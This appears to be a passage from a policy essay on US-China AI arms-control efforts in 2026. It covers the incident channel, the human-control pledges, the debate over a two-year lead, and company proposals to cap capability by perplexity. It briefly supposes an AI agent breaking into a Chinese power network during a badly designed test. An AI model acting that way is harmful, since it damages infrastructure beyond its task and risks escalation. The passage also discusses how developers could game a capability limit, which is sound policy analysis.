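Shanahan, a retired American general, worries more about AI in the systems that inform leaders. A program that misreads satellite images could mislead a president who still makes the final decision, and people tend to trust machines too much when time is short. Many ordinary military networks feed into the nuclear command systems. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but Biden and Xi later mentioned only the decision itself.

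### The Washington summit

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the meeting, American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

The US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents" in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese State Council published almost the same text with "AI" in place of "SI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the governments agreed to limit superintelligence, or even to focus on it. The White House said that both sides had adopted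 the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but China's state news agency kept to "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. The channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a badly designed test, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

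Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel restrains AI development or includes verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The Cold War precedent is the 1963 Hotline Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed nine years before the ABM Treaty.

Whether this was enough depends on what the summit could have achieved. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had argued in July for this kind of modest exchange. They wanted technical experts to compare methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They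 wanted export controls excluded so that the talks would not stall as they had in Geneva. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Humans and "major military actions"

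Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, China. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

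This pledge is wider than the 2024 one because it covers conventional war. It is also vaguer, and its wording comes from an American official's spoken account of what Xi accepted. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who takes ten seconds to approve a hundred targets chosen by a computer counts as "involved", and a cyberattack that shuts down an air-defence network may or may not count as a "major" action. Outside observers would struggle to check even a clear rule, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

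| Date | What the leaders agreed | Kind of measure | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Restricts a use | White House summary |
| September 2026 | Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Opens a channel | Both governments |
| September 2026 | A line of communication for AI incidents | Opens a channel | Both governments |
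| November 2026 | Humans are involved in AI's military decisions, with no autonomy for major actions | Restricts a use | Bessent's interview |

Both pledges leave each country free to build any AI system. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, banned most of the equipment for a national missile defence, so neither government had to rely on promises about how the other would use it.

### Where the two-year lead comes from

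Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that American policymakers believe the United States should extend its lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating an AI agreement, but does not name any of them. The idea seems to come from Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Mahmood's account of past treaties closely follows one of McGuire's articles, in places almost word for word.

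McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimated that much tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to "eighteen or twenty-four". He did not make a two-year lead a condition for negotiating, and he supported talks in the meantime if they dealt only with safety. The two-year lead is therefore better described as one analyst's strategy than as an American negotiating position.

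In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published during the September summit, McGuire writes that rivals have agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal, or when one had concluded that it could not win. His main example of the second case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. China still thinks it can overtake the United States in AI, so in his view Washington must first convince it otherwise.

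The Pentagon also sought an advantage in 1970 and 1971, but it wanted unequal terms in the treaty itself, which Moscow refused. McGuire wants to gain the advantage before a treaty, so that China will accept less. He could reply that the Soviet Union did not yet think it was losing in 1971 but did by 1987.

Timing is a serious difficulty for his plan. If tighter controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, the gap would widen by half a month every month. Starting in May 2026, the gap would take 32 months to grow from eight months to 24, which would be the beginning of 2029. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, it would take 16 months. The two countries would be racing throughout, perhaps even after AI could improve itself.

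A longer lead would also make the United States less willing to sign. In the earlier example of a race that might end in catastrophe, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning preferred equal restraint if it put the risk of catastrophe above 37.5 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer restraint only if it put the risk above 47 per cent. China would be keener to bargain, but the United States would probably accept only an agreement that preserved much of its lead.

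Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept such terms, because he expects it to refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown instead. This is closer to 1972, when pressure and bargaining produced equal limits on missile defences.

American policy partly follows McGuire's advice. He had complained that Chinese firms could use American chips remotely through cloud services. Since 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But on 2 December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described the United States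 as still choosing between deals with China over technology and strict controls, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

### China's position

Xi said at the September summit that AI development must always be "under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Days later, the Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). It had warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan nevertheless calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

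China may want talks for several reasons. Mahmood writes that its top intelligence official has described AI as a serious threat to Communist Party rule, which would give Beijing a reason to fear uncontrollable AI regardless of what the United States did. China may also want relief from export controls. McGuire and the Carnegie Endowment both say the Chinese delegation wanted this in Geneva, although both accounts are American. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises.

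Binding limits face suspicion in China. McGuire writes that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a similar reaction in Beijing. When the columnist brought up the decade of work that led to American-Soviet nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) cites Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI were trying to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to report this view, but the view is consistent with McGuire's account.

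The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute, claims the opposite, that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. The two accounts are compatible if China likes general pledges but resists limits that others could check. The agreements so far are all general pledges, but these also constrain the United States least, so they are little evidence of which government is the obstacle.

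### What the companies have proposed

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote in a report on recursive self-improvement that slowing AI development, if that were possible, "would likely be a good thing". Its condition was that several leading developers in more than one country would have to slow down together. The company said that AI was already writing 80 per cent of its code. Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agreed with the warning but thought that Anthropic had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. He thought the breakthrough that the company feared was perhaps two years away.

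Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that six weeks later Anthropic was also urging tighter export controls to extend the American lead. The two positions are compatible, since a company that wants to slow down without being overtaken has reason to hold its rivals back, but Chinese experts call this very combination containment.

In September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and OpenAI head Sam Altman each said their company was slowing its development, ABC News reported. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead as a result. Trump played down the need to slow, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

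On 29 September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal safety controls and outside audits. Mahmood objects that it is not legally binding and does not cover autonomous weapons. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures govern how carefully companies build AI but do not limit what it can do.

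On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems could exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limit in steps, each time only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

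They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the measure of text prediction favoured by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower. If the companies stopped for a safety review whenever perplexity fell by 5 per cent, a review would come about every four months at the rate of improvement in OpenAI's figures since February 2026 (assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual). At the earlier rate, it would have come every 28 months. A limit tied to results would therefore adjust to sudden progress, unlike a yearly schedule.

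Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure is easy to game because it leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put more effort into that later stage of training, making the model more capable while its perplexity stayed within the limit. Kaplan expected the limit to encourage companies to do this. The United States and the Soviet Union had used MIRVs to exploit a similar gap in the Interim Agreement of 1972.

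No single measurement tracks AI capability as closely as the treaty's threshold tracked what a radar could do. A combination of perplexity, training computation and tests of practical tasks would be harder to manipulate, but companies would have to agree on how much weight to give each. They would have a commercial interest in the weights, because any limit would restrict the highest-scoring company first.
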